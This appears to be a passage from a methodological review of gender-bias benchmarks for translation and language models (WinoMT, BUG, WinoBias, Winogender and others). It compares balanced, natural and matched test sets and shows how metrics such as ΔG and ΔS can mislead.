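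One defence of equal shares is that a ΔS of zero is the correct result for a system that ignores professions, even though it does not show that the system has low bias overall. An uneven set would not solve this problem, because the system's preference for men could then affect its ΔS.

Saunders and Byrne therefore also report the ratio of masculine to feminine translations. This ratio is easy to interpret on a balanced set, because a correct system would score close to 1. But a system that makes every carpenter a man and every nurse a woman would also score 1, so the ratio alone can't reveal this kind of stereotyping.

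*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) uses a stricter measure that detects both kinds of system. It reorganises WinoMT into 1,582 matched pairs. In one pair, for example, a housekeeper is "he" in one sentence and "she" in the other. A system gets credit for a pair only if it translates both sentences correctly. The table shows what three extreme systems would score on a set with four equal cells and no neutral sentences. ΔR is again the recall gap between men and women.

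| System | Accuracy | ΔR | ΔS | Masculine-to-feminine ratio | Pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes everyone masculine | 50% | 100 | 0 | No feminine forms | 0% |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0% |
| Always correct | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

A tester can't tell the first system from the second by accuracy or the pair score, and so still needs ΔR and ΔS to see what kind of error a system makes.

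### The neutral sentences

The 240 sentences with "they" make up only 6% of WinoMT but can change the sign of ΔG. Many of the target languages require a masculine or feminine form for the profession, so a system usually has to use one. A masculine form counts as a false positive for men, which lowers masculine F1 and therefore ΔG.

Choubey and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models, A and B, which are equally accurate for men and women. Model A makes all the neutral people masculine, and model B makes half of them masculine and half feminine. The table applies their example to an assumed 1,800 men, 1,800 women and 240 neutral people, and adds a third model that does better on men.

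| Model | Recall, men and women | Neutral people | ΔG | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 80% | All masculine | −5.0 | 0 |
| B | 80% and 80% | Half masculine, half feminine | 0 | 0 |
| C | 90% and 70% | All masculine | −0.6 | 20 |

Model A chooses the masculine more often than Model B does, yet its ΔG suggests that it favours women. Model C is right much more often for men than for women, but its ΔG is close to zero.

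The neutral sentences explain only part of C's result. Without them, its ΔG would be 4, still far below its ΔR of 20. C often renders women as masculine, which lowers its masculine precision and offsets much of its advantage in masculine recall.

Choubey and colleagues saw the same pattern in real systems. Their English-to-German system had a ΔG of 0.4 and a ΔR of 18.8, and their English-to-French system had a ΔG of −0.2 and a ΔR of 13.3. After they added gender-balanced sentences to the German system's training data, ΔR fell to −0.3 and ΔG to −4.4. The system was now almost equal by ΔR, but had moved from near-equality to favouring women by ΔG. These results also cast doubt on some earlier ones, such as the ΔG of 0.0 that Stanovsky and colleagues reported for Microsoft Translator's German. That score does not establish that the system was right equally often for men and women.

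ΔR is also incomplete because it leaves out the neutral sentences. Models A and B both score zero, even though A always translates neutral people as masculine. To measure that tendency, a tester has to count the translations of neutral sentences separately. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* does this by adding a third version with a neutral cue to every pair and recording how often the system chooses each gender.

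Testers also need to state how they label the neutral sentences. Grouping them with the feminine sentences would raise the feminine share of WinoMT to 53%, and every masculine translation of "they" would then count as an error against women.

### What equal counts leave uneven

A test set with equal shares can still contain stereotypes of very different strength. In the US figures that Zhao and colleagues used, men hold an average of 75% of the jobs in the male half of the WinoBias occupation list, and women hold an average of 76% in the female half. But occupations vary widely within each half. In 17 of the 40, at least 80% of workers are of one gender, while in six, each gender holds between 40% and 60% of the jobs. A set built only from those 17 would also be balanced, but it would probably show a larger stereotype gap for the same model.

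One way to deal with this is to score each occupation separately. Rudinger and colleagues compared each system's preference for female pronouns in an occupation with the percentage of women who work in it. The correlation was 0.55 for the rule-based system and 0.31 for each of the other two. This comparison is possible because "he" and "she" appear equally often within every occupation.

Rudinger and colleagues note that a statistical system can become overconfident about occupations that are rare in its training data, and so show strong bias on them. Equal shares give these occupations as much weight in the score as common ones, so the score may overstate the bias that users would meet in ordinary text.

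The type of sentence can change how systems compare. On the WinoBias test sentences, Zhao and colleagues found these differences in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences:

| System | Type 1 (knowledge of the world) | Type 2 (grammar) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 27.2 | 11.3 |
| Feature-based | 4.6 | 10.7 |

The neural system looks far more biased than the other system on type 1 sentences, but the two look almost equally biased on type 2. A balanced test set made up mostly of type 2 sentences would hide most of the difference.

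Winogender has equal numbers of pronouns for each gender but not for each grammatical case. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), in *WinoPron*, counted 89 sentence templates with forms such as "he", 27 with forms such as "his" and only 4 with forms such as "him". They built a corrected set with 120 of each, and every system they tested scored lower on it, by an average of 10 F1 points.

The case mix appears to explain part of this drop. FLAN-T5-xl, a language model trained to follow instructions, was right for 94.3% of the "he" forms, 89.3% of the "his" forms and 81.9% of the "him" forms. These figures average 92.8% when weighted by Winogender's mix of cases and 88.5% when weighted equally, so the mix could account for about half of the model's 8.4-point drop in F1. The corrected set also repairs faulty sentences and adds the pronoun "xe", which may explain the rest.

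Sentence length is less of a problem in WinoBias, because every sentence appears with both "he" and "she", so the masculine and feminine sentences are equally long. The stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences are too. Length therefore can't create a gap by itself, but it can still affect the size of one if a model relies more on stereotypes in longer sentences.

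## The view that test sets should keep natural proportions

Supporters of natural proportions want a test that shows how often a system will make mistakes in ordinary use. If testers draw sentences at random from the text the system will process, each kind of sentence is about as common in the test as in use, so the error rate in the test estimates the error rate users will meet. A score on a balanced test set doesn't provide this estimate, because ordinary text isn't balanced.

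With random sampling, testers also don't need to know in advance which features of a sentence matter. They can only balance the features they think of, such as pronouns and professions, while a random sample also reproduces the usual mix of sentence lengths, topics and numbers of people.

The proportions of men and women in a test set can change which system scores better. Suppose system A is right for 95% of men and 60% of women, and system B for 85% of men and 80% of women. If 76% of the people in the text are men, A makes about 13 mistakes per 100 sentences and B makes about 16. On a test with equal numbers of men and women, A makes 22.5 and B makes 17.5. A user whose text mentions mostly men would therefore see fewer mistakes with A, but about 10 of A's 13 mistakes would concern women, which the total doesn't show.

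### How Levy and colleagues built BUG

The main test set of this kind is BUG, which Levy and colleagues collected from existing English text. They derived 14 grammatical patterns from the artificial sentences of Winogender and WinoBias, each linking a profession to a pronoun. One pattern matches a noun such as "officer" followed by a clause in which the officer distinguished "himself" or "herself". They then used a search engine for grammatical structures to find matches in Wikipedia, in PubMed's abstracts of medical papers, and in research papers on Covid-19.

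Levy and colleagues kept a sentence only if its noun was on a list of 183 professions from the US census. This removed nouns that don't refer to people and nouns that are gendered by definition, such as "princess". They labelled the rest using 2015 US figures.

Seventeen people checked about 1,700 of the sentences and found the assigned gender correct in 85%. In most of the errors that Levy and colleagues examined, the pronoun referred to someone other than the professional. For example, a sentence about a physician who respects "her autonomy" was labeled as describing a female physician, although "her" referred to the patient. The checked sentences form a separate set, Gold BUG.

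The full set has 108,419 sentences, of which 82,270 are masculine and 26,149 feminine. It contains 54,009 stereotypical, 29,877 anti-stereotypical and 24,533 neutral sentences. Stereotypically male professions are about twice as common as stereotypically female ones.

These totals allow a rough estimate of the four cells, which Levy and colleagues did not publish. If the labelled sentences have three men for every woman and two male professions for every female one, and 64% of them are stereotypical, then 100 labelled sentences divide as follows:

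| | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male profession | 53 | 14 |
| Stereotypically female profession | 22 | 11 |

### Whether artificial sentences behave differently

Levy and colleagues also object that artificial sentences differ from the text that models learned from. When a model processes an unfamiliar kind of sentence, it may rely on general patterns it has learned, and so appear more biased than it would on ordinary text.

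Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, tested this on four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They cut Wikipedia descriptions of occupations short at a point where a pronoun could follow. For example, one sentence says what a tailor does and stops after "where". They compared these with short templates such as "The tailor said that". The average difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was 0.04 to 0.06 with the Wikipedia sentences and 0.14 to 0.18 with the templates.

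Much of the difference in the templates had little to do with occupations. When Alnegheimish and colleagues replaced the occupation with "person", 56% to 77% of the difference remained, depending on the model. The difference also varied with the wording. It was 0.27 after "drove because" and 0.006 after "wanted that", partly because some phrases make any pronoun more likely.

However, the Wikipedia sentences did not isolate the effect of occupation either. In the two larger models, replacing the occupation with "person" did not reduce the difference. The sentences had also been edited considerably. Alnegheimish and colleagues themselves warn against calling either kind of test more accurate.

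Longer sentences can reveal problems that don't appear in short ones. BUG's sentences average 30.6 words, against 14.3 in WinoMT, and 35% of BUG's sentences contain more than one pronoun. Levy and colleagues found that translation models' stereotype gap grew with the number of pronouns. WinoMT can't show this effect because each of its sentences has only one gendered pronoun.

Natural sentences are also easier because they often have no other noun of a different gender that the model could confuse with the right one. Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models*, measured how often a translated profession and its pronoun had the same gender. Opus-MT averaged 59% on WinoMT and 83% on Gold BUG across six languages. Yehudai and colleagues then looked at 50 BUG sentences translated into Hebrew and 50 into French.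 There was no such noun in 45 of the Hebrew translations and 33 of the French ones.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the test's purpose. Testing whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to requires sentences with two plausible candidates. But if most ordinary sentences have only one, a test made entirely of two-candidate sentences will overstate how often users encounter errors.

### Testing BUG's explanation of its own scores

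Levy and colleagues translated BUG into eight languages with three models. The average accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 47.6% in earlier work on artificial sentences. BUG has three masculine sentences for every feminine one and two stereotypical sentences for every anti-stereotypical one, and they attribute the higher accuracy to these proportions. They describe the gender gap (ΔG) and the stereotype gap (ΔS) as relative measures, and say their values are similar to those in earlier work.

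The explanation for accuracy is plausible, because a system that made every person masculine would be right in 76% of BUG's sentences but only 47% of WinoMT's. Its score on BUG would be better than the average of the three real models.

But the shares probably don't explain the whole 22-point increase. Weighting the four cells in Manna and colleagues' figures by the estimated BUG shares, rather than equally, raises their three models' accuracy by only 11 to 14 points. The earlier work also tested older systems, which could account for much of the rest.

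Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024), in *The power of Prompts*, provide a better comparison, because they scored the same systems on WinoMT and on Gold BUG. Gold BUG's shares are close to those of the full set: 78% of its sentences are masculine, and 67% of the labelled ones are stereotypical. Average accuracy was 7.5 points higher on Gold BUG for translation into Catalan, but only about 1 point higher for Spanish. These are some of the Catalan results, with the WinoMT score first:

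| System | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 57.1 → 62.3 | 11.9 → 20.6 | 23.9 → 26.7 |
| NLLB-200 | 60.9 → 62.1 | 6.1 → 19.5 | 28.1 → 13.6 |
| M2M-100 | 51.5 → 60.4 | 19.6 → 26.5 | 24.6 → 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 48.0 → 57.7 | 26.2 → 37.8 | 32.8 → 18.7 |

The gaps changed as well. In the 17 such comparisons that Sant and colleagues made across both languages, ΔG was higher on Gold BUG in 15 and ΔS was lower in 16. The order of the systems also changed. NLLB-200 has a larger stereotype gap than Google Translate on WinoMT, but a gap about half as large on Gold BUG.

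The F1 formula predicts this higher ΔG. The earlier example model, which was right for 80% of men and 80% of women, would have a ΔG of 22 on Gold BUG's 1,337 masculine and 383 feminine sentences. The class sizes alone could therefore explain NLLB-200's 13-point increase.

The same calculation weakens some of the original BUG results. On the full set, a model that is 80% accurate for both men and women would have a ΔG of about 20. Opus-MT scored 19.1 for Arabic and mBART scored 14.8 for Hebrew, so neither score is good evidence that the model does better on men. The third model, a small version of M2M-100, scored between 43.9 and 55.2, which is too high for class sizes to explain.

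ΔS is harder to interpret because the shares can raise or lower it. If ΔS is a difference in accuracy, a system that makes everyone masculine would be right in 53 of the 64 stereotypical sentences in the estimated table (83%) and in 22 of the 36 anti-stereotypical ones (61%). Its ΔS would be 22, although it ignores professions. But averaging F1 over men and women within each group can lower ΔS, as in the earlier example with a false gap of −9. Sant and colleagues' lower values may come from this averaging effect, from the easier sentences that Yehudai and colleagues found, or from both.

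Similar values on BUG and WinoMT therefore do not confirm each other. The same caution applies to linking pronouns to people in English, where SpanBERT had a ΔS of 6.0 on Gold BUG, compared with 13.5 for the systems that Zhao and colleagues tested. Levy and colleagues suggest that SpanBERT's greater size may explain the smaller gap, but the test sentences and the share of stereotypical ones also differed.

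### Balanced BUG

For more controlled tests, Levy and colleagues drew a subset called Balanced BUG. It has 25,844 sentences, half masculine and half feminine, and half stereotypical and half anti-stereotypical. These totals could come from four equal cells of 6,461 sentences, or from an uneven mix of professions like the earlier one with 80 male and 40 female. An uneven mix would let ΔG and ΔS affect each other.

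Testing one model on both the full set and Balanced BUG would show how much the shares matter, since both contain the same kind of natural sentences. Levy and colleagues published no scores on Balanced BUG, and the later studies by Sant and colleagues and by Yehudai and colleagues used Gold BUG.

Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*. They drew four equal groups of sentences from Gold BUG, but reported scores only for that balanced sample. The 3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 translated gender correctly into Spanish in 52.5% of cases, and scored 10.1 points higher on men. Sant and colleagues used the 1.3-billion-parameter version on the whole of Gold BUG and found an accuracy of 65.2% and a ΔG of 17.5. Balancing should lower both accuracy and the gender gap, and both were lower in the balanced sample.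 But the two studies used different models and measured the gap differently, and Sánchez and colleagues left out sentences for which another model had produced incomplete output.

Orgad and Belinkov provide the cleanest comparison on natural text. When they balanced a test set of biographies, the correlation for precision changed sign. They conclude that balanced sets are preferable for measuring bias in a model, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what the model has learned. But for someone who will run the classifier on biographies with the original mix, the original test set gives a better estimate of how reliable the label "nurse" will be.

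A test set can use realistic sentences without keeping natural proportions. *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2023) uses WinoMT alongside MT-GenEval, a translation test with equal numbers of realistic masculine and feminine sentences. A test like MT-GenEval avoids the problems of templates, but testers have to reweight its results to estimate the total error rate in ordinary text.

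### Which text counts as natural

The shares in BUG vary a good deal between its three sources:

| Source | Sentences | Masculine | Stereotypical, among labelled sentences | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80,045 | 80% | 66% | 7% |
| PubMed abstracts | 24,307 | 66% | 53% | 68% |
| Covid-19 research | 4,067 | 63% | 59% | 59% |
| All of BUG | 108,419 | 76% | 64% | 23% |

In PubMed, anti-stereotypical sentences (3,665) are almost as common as stereotypical ones (4,099). In Wikipedia, stereotypical sentences are nearly twice as common as anti-stereotypical ones. If Levy and colleagues had searched only PubMed's medical abstracts, they would not have found the usual 2:1 ratio, and the always-masculine system would have scored 66% instead of 76%.

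BUG's overall shares mostly reflect those of Wikipedia, which supplied 74% of the sentences. Wikipedia supplied so many partly because of the search patterns, which found six times as many sentences there as in PubMed, relative to the size of each source. Different patterns might have produced a different mix.

Even within Wikipedia, the natural gender ratio depends on which sentences are selected. GAP, another test for linking pronouns to people, also takes its sentences from Wikipedia, but its pronouns could each refer to more than one named person. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the first automatic search found nine masculine passages for every feminine one, compared with about four to one in BUG's Wikipedia sentences. GAP's creators then added feminine examples until there were as many as masculine ones. Their paper, *Mind the GAP* (2018), criticizes earlier test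 sets in which only 27% to 33% of the gendered pronouns were feminine.

The share of each gender also depends on what a researcher counts. Gadhia and colleagues examined about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses used to fine-tune OLMo 3. Female words such as "she" and "woman" were 7.7% more common than male ones, but for most of the 15 occupations they studied, the people mentioned were mostly men. A tester who sampled only sentences about those occupations would therefore get a masculine majority, even though sampling all gendered sentences in the collection could give a slight feminine one.

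The choice of text can matter more than whether it is natural. Sant and colleagues also tested NLLB-200 on MuST-SHE, which is built from TED talks. The model's ΔG for Catalan was 1.0 on that test, compared with 19.5 on Gold BUG. The two tests score translations differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a claim about bias "on real text" needs to name the text.

Published text may also differ from what people give to a system. Encyclopedia articles and medical abstracts are a small part of what people translate, and they are even less like the questions people ask a chatbot. To estimate the errors users meet, a tester needs a sample of actual requests, or at least a reason to think the chosen text resembles them. BUG's sentences are naturally worded, but their proportions depend on the sources and patterns that Levy and colleagues chose.

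### Rare combinations and wrong labels

Natural sampling yields few examples of the people whom models most often get wrong. If 2% of the mechanics in a collection are women, a sample of 1,000 sentences about mechanics would include roughly 20 that describe women. If a model got half of those 20 right, its accuracy score would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Gold BUG has 383 feminine sentences for a list of 183 professions, or about two per profession, which is too few to measure accuracy for women separately in most of them.

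With a large enough sample, a tester can keep the natural shares for the total score and still report each cell with reasonable precision. The full BUG set has 29,877 anti-stereotypical sentences, almost 19 times as many as WinoMT, even though their share is smaller. A larger sample helps less with individual professions, since some are rare.

A larger test set doesn't correct wrong labels, which distort results most for rare groups. Suppose that in 1,000 sentences about mechanics, 20 of the mechanics are women, and the search program wrongly labels 20 of the men as women because "her" refers to a customer. Then 2% of all the labels are wrong, but half of the mechanics labeled as women are men. Translations that correctly use masculine forms for those men would count as errors, and the model would seem worse on women than it is. BUG's 85% accuracy is an average over all its sentences, so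 the accuracy for a rare combination could be much lower.

### Recent tests based on real questions and human writing

Since 2025, researchers have tried to make bias tests more like real chatbot use, but making the content realistic has not given the tests natural proportions. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that older test sets lack variety and don't resemble real chatbot conversations. Its questions are realistic in style, but a language model generates them and people then check them, so the proportions in the test set reflect how the questions were generated rather than what users ask.

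*Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) uses questions about education, jobs, personal finance and health that people had posted on Reddit, Quora and other forums. The researchers added the asker's gender where needed, producing about 870 questions in versions for men and women. The test set therefore draws its topics and wording from real people, but the researchers set the equal shares of men and women.

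They then measured how much information several language models gave in reply. Within each of the four subjects, they found no significant difference between men and women. For most individual questions, however, one gender got a noticeably better answer, and these differences largely cancelled out. Prabhune and colleagues point out that a user typically asks one question, not a whole category. An average over natural proportions could hide such differences too, so a test set that matches the proportions of real use may not produce a score that describes what an individual user experiences.

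For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had a hundred people in Ireland, India and the United States write 640 short texts to fixed quotas, instead of using existing text. The 180 texts about occupations are split equally among stereotypically male, stereotypically female and neutral occupations. The male occupations appear with "she" in 20 texts and "he" in 10, and the female ones with "he" in 20 and "she" in 10. Anti-stereotypical texts therefore outnumber stereotypical ones by two to one, the reverse of Gold BUG.

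Half of the occupation texts use "they" or no pronoun, and this share affects the result even more. Kotek and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two chat models available in early 2025, to rewrite the texts as journalism or humour. The models introduced a wrong gender in fewer than 5% of cases when a text contained "he" or "she", but they introduced a gender much more often when the text didn't state one. The same models would therefore introduce gender less often overall in a collection of ordinary messages with more gendered pronouns.

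## The view that sentences should be matched or free of stereotypes

Balanced and natural test sets both contain stereotyped sentences but include different shares of each kind. Some researchers instead change the sentences to make the shares matter less. They can use only matched pairs or, more strictly, also remove every word that tends to appear with one gender. If a model still prefers "he" in a sentence without such words, stereotyped wording can't easily explain the preference.

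### What a matched pair cancels

The score a model gives a sentence, measured as a log-probability, can be split into three parts: how likely the context is, how likely the gendered word is in general, and how well the word fits the context. Subtracting the "she" version from the "he" version gives

difference = (general score of "he" − general score of "she") + (fit of "he" − fit of "she")

Matching the sentences cancels out the context's probability. Without matching, if a test's feminine sentences happened to contain rare words, they would score lower and the model would seem biased against women.

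However, the general preference for one word and the fit both remain. The fit depends on the whole sentence, including the verb, the other people mentioned and the distance between the words, so a tester can't assume it comes from the profession.

A second pair can remove the general preference. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, compared "Boys are good at math" with "Girls are good at math", and then did the same for "bad at math". These are the average log-probabilities per token that Llama-3.1-8B gave each ending:

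| Ending | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

Taken separately, the two pairs suggest that the model associates both being good at math and being bad at math with girls, which is contradictory. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives +0.15, so the model associates being good at math with boys slightly more than it does being bad at math. Stepanova and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in 17% to 30% of the stereotypes they tested, across nine models and four languages. The stereotypes also covered groups other than men and women.

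### How UnStereoEval finds stereotype-free sentences

Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, combined matched pairs with a filter for gendered wording. Their method, UnStereoEval, starts from the Pile, a large public collection of text used to train several language models. They counted how often each word appears within a ten-word window of "she" and of "he", and turned the counts into pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

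PMI(w, g) = log [P(w, g) / (P(w) × P(g))]

The gender score of a word is the difference between its two PMI values:

δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

A positive score means the word leans towards "she", and a negative score means it leans towards "he". A sentence gets the score of its most strongly gendered word. The filter keeps the sentence only if the absolute value of that score is below a chosen limit, such as 0.65.

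Few sentences in WinoBias and Winogender pass, because both datasets are built around gendered professions. A limit of 0.65 reduced WinoBias from 1,586 pairs to 409 and Winogender from 240 to 107.

Belem and colleagues therefore also generated new sentences. They picked 500 words with scores near zero and asked ChatGPT to write sentences containing each word and a pronoun, half with "he" and half with "she". They then swapped the pronoun to make a matched pair, removed pairs in which either version sounded unnatural, and applied the filter. One of the resulting sentences is "We appreciate that she's here". Six people checked 100 sentences from each generated set and judged about 97% of them neutral.

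### What the 28 models preferred

Belem and colleagues call a model fair on a pair of sentences if neither version gets more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The 28 models they tested were fair on only 9% to 41% of the shortest generated stereotype-free sentences, and on about 3% to 44% of the filtered Winogender pairs.

The filter made surprisingly little difference. The table shows the percentage of fair pairs before and after filtering at 0.65, for four of the models:

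| Model | Short generated sentences | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 39.9 → 40.8 | 19.0 → 20.5 | 32.9 → 40.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | 36.9 → 38.3 | 13.0 → 14.4 | 26.3 → 34.6 |
| MPT 30B | 9.0 → 9.0 | 14.8 → 14.2 | 26.7 → 26.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 16.8 → 17.4 | 13.2 → 15.9 | 24.6 → 30.8 |

Removing three quarters of WinoBias raised Llama-2 70B's result by only 1.4 points. Strongly gendered words therefore can't explain most of the model's preferences on this test.

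Whether the model favoured "she" or "he" depended heavily on the sentences. The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which it favoured "she" minus the percentage in which it favoured "he", for filtered sentences only.

| Model | Short generated sentences | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | +13 | −45 | −55 |
| Llama-2 70B | −27 | −65 | −42 |
| MPT 30B | +58 | −72 | −57 |
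| OLMo-7B | +48 | −72 | −67 |

MPT 30B strongly favours women on short everyday sentences, but a tester who used only WinoBias would conclude that it strongly favours men. A test that uses only stereotyped professions can't reveal this difference, because it has no neutral sentences for comparison. It may also lead a tester to blame the professions for a preference that the model would show without them.

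Still, the filter cannot guarantee that a sentence is "stereotype-free". It judges a sentence by its most gendered word, so a sentence with ten words that each lean slightly towards women passes as easily as a sentence with one, although the ten words together give a model a stronger gender cue. It also misses phrases that are gendered even though their individual words are not.

Treating a score of zero as neutral is also a problem. Suppose "he" appears 2,000 times in a collection and "she" 1,000 times, and that a word appears near "he" 20 times and near "she" 10 times. The word occurs near 1% of each pronoun's uses, so its score is zero. But a model that had learned these counts perfectly would give "he" twice the probability of "she" beside that word, and Belem and colleagues would count it as unfair. The greater frequency of "he" could therefore explain some of the male preference on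 WinoBias and Winogender. It can't explain why MPT 30B and OLMo-7B favour "she" in the generated sentences. Belem and colleagues found no obvious patterns in the sentences that might explain the preferences. Larger models weren't consistently fairer, and removing duplicate text from the training data helped some models and hurt others.

Filtering also changes a test's composition. It does not ensure equal numbers of stereotypically male and female professions, so a balanced set such as WinoBias can become unbalanced when most of its sentences are removed.

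### Removing the profession

In *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, Sabir and Sharma (2025) used ChatGPT to draft sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by him", and three people corrected them. The resulting set, GenderLexicon, has 837 different sentences, each with "him", "her" and "them". A second version replaces only the profession, so "the chef" becomes "someone" while the verb and object stay the same.

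GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, preferred "him" in 51% of the sentences with a profession and in 40% of those with "someone". For GPT-J-6B, the figures were 53% and 41%. Professions therefore made both models more likely to prefer "him", and without them both models favoured women.

This result depends on the replacement word. When Sabir and Sharma used "person" instead of "someone", GPT-J-6B preferred "him" in 65% of the sentences, more than with the professions. The two words mean almost the same thing, but switching them moved the result by 24 points and changed its direction. But on WinoBias, the two words gave similar results.

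Sabir and Sharma also estimated how much the remaining words contribute. They took the probability of each pronoun and adjusted it by how similar the pronoun is to the verb, the object or the profession:

adjusted score = P(pronoun | sentence)^(1 − similarity)

Probabilities are below 1, so a smaller exponent makes the score larger. A pronoun closely related to "crafted", for instance, gets a larger increase in its score. The similarities come from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them.

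The objects favoured women with all five sets of embeddings, with "him" ahead in 36% to 47% of the sentences. GenderLexicon provides only weak evidence for Sabir and Sharma's conclusion that verbs favour men. For verbs, "him" was ahead in 46% to 55% of the sentences, and in fewer than half with two of the five sets. When "someone" replaced the profession, the verbs favoured women with all five. On WinoBias and Winogender, the verbs favoured men strongly, at 81% to 98%.

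The results show that removing professions leaves other gendered words in the sentence. A tester who wants to remove them all has to decide which words count as gendered, and people don't always agree. *The Confidence Trap* reports only moderate agreement among people who labelled GenderLexicon sentences as male or female, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Many of the professions were rare, and Sabir and Sharma found that people tended to label unfamiliar professions male until told to look them up.

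### Rewording a matched test

If matching removed the effect of context, rewording both sentences of a pair in the same way should leave the bias score roughly unchanged. Selvam and colleagues tested this on Winogender. They added adjectives or clauses such as "who just returned from the beach", or replaced words with near-synonyms, such as "stellar" with "amazing" in "stellar performance". They kept the professions, the pronouns and their shares the same.

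The score is the percentage of he–she pairs in which a system links the two pronouns to different people. A higher score means more measured bias. The "participant" is the other person in the sentence, such as the engineer's client.

| Version of Winogender | SpanBERT | Longformer | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
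| Clause after the participant | 10.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| Adjective after the occupation | 4.9 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 15.6 | 25.5 |
| Synonyms | 7.9 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 |

SpanBERT looks less biased than Longformer on the original test and more biased once a clause follows the participant. UnifiedQA large is slightly better than the base version on the original, but 10 points worse when an adjective follows the occupation. (The paper's text describes that last change as a fall in bias for the large model, but its table shows a rise.)

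The likely reason is that the added words interact with gender. For example, a system might link "she", but not "he", to whichever person is nearer. A clause that increases the distance would then change the "she" answers but not the "he" answers. Subtraction would not remove this effect, because it removes only what affects both sentences equally.

Some of these changes are small in absolute terms. Winogender has 240 he–she pairs, so SpanBERT's rise from 5.8% to 7.9% with synonyms is a change of only five pairs. Differences of two or three points between systems are also weak evidence on a test of this size. UnifiedQA large's 10-point rise, about 24 pairs, is harder to dismiss.

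Selvam and colleagues found larger effects on BiasNLI, which tests whether a model draws conclusions that don't follow. Given "The doctor bought a bagel", a model must say whether "The man bought a bagel" follows from the first sentence, contradicts it or is neutral. Neutral is always correct, so a higher percentage of neutral answers means less bias. The researchers then negated both sentences, as in "The doctor did not buy a bagel".

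| Model | Neutral answers, original | Neutral answers, negated |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo-based model | 41.6% | 13.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| ALBERT | 44.8% | 45.8% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 51.3% | 62.6% |

The ELMo-based model's score fell from 41.64 to 13.40, and its ranking relative to RoBERTa-base reversed. The scores are percentages of correct neutral answers, so the model became more biased by this measure, although the paper calls the change a reduction in bias. Negation can also confuse a model for reasons unrelated to gender, and the score can't separate that confusion from bias.

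Template sentences may also exaggerate the size of an effect. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measures how clearly a language model's internal representations separate the two versions of a matched pair. When a second model paraphrased the templates into more natural sentences, the gender separation in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3 to 2.8. The two versions were still easy to tell apart, so the paraphrases changed the size of the effect more than the basic finding.

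### Which professions are in the test

Matching makes men and women equally common within each profession, but the tester still chooses the professions. In the earlier example, all the pairs were matched, yet the score of a model that always prefers "he" still moved from 80 to 20 as the share of stereotypically male professions changed. Even if half the professions are stereotypically male, the score depends on which professions the tester chooses.

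BiasNLI is a good test of this because its sentences come from templates and a list of 164 occupations. In the redraws mentioned earlier, Selvam and colleagues kept about 16 of these at a time. The three models with overlapping scores were ALBERT, DistilRoBERTa and the ELMo-based model. The ranges narrowed when they kept a quarter or half of the list, though some overlap remained.

BiasNLI has about two million sentence pairs, so the variation doesn't come from a shortage of sentences. What matters is the number of occupations. If a model's scores on single occupations have a standard deviation of SD, and the tester draws n occupations from a list of N, the margin of error of the average is roughly

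margin = 2 × (SD / √n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

With an assumed standard deviation of 20 points and the list of 164, the margins are as follows:

| Occupations drawn | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 16 | ±10 points |
| 41 | ±5 points |
| 82 | ±3 points |

On the full list, ALBERT and the ELMo-based model are only 3.2 points apart, so a sample of 16 occupations could easily put either one ahead. Writing more sentences about the same 16 occupations would do little to make the ranking more reliable.

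The full list is also a sample, since there are far more than 164 occupations. For conclusions about occupations in general, the last factor in the formula is therefore close to 1, and the 40 occupations in WinoBias would give a margin of about 6 points with the same assumed spread. Selvam and colleagues suggest using more varied sentences and reporting a range instead of a single score. That range should come from redrawing the occupations, because redrawing individual sentences would make the score look more certain than it is.

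### Matched pairs and current chat models

Most of the systems in these experiments predate today's chat models, which are far better at working out whom a pronoun refers to but still tend to prefer "he". Sabir and Sharma tested several OpenAI models on sentences from WinoBias and Winogender that they had edited to leave only one gendered profession. An example is "The person argued with the designer and slapped him in the face". The table shows how often each model chose the male pronoun and the share of sentences human annotators labelled male.

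| | WinoBias | Winogender | GenderLexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 49% | 58% | 54% |
| ChatGPT | 70% | 88% | 80% |
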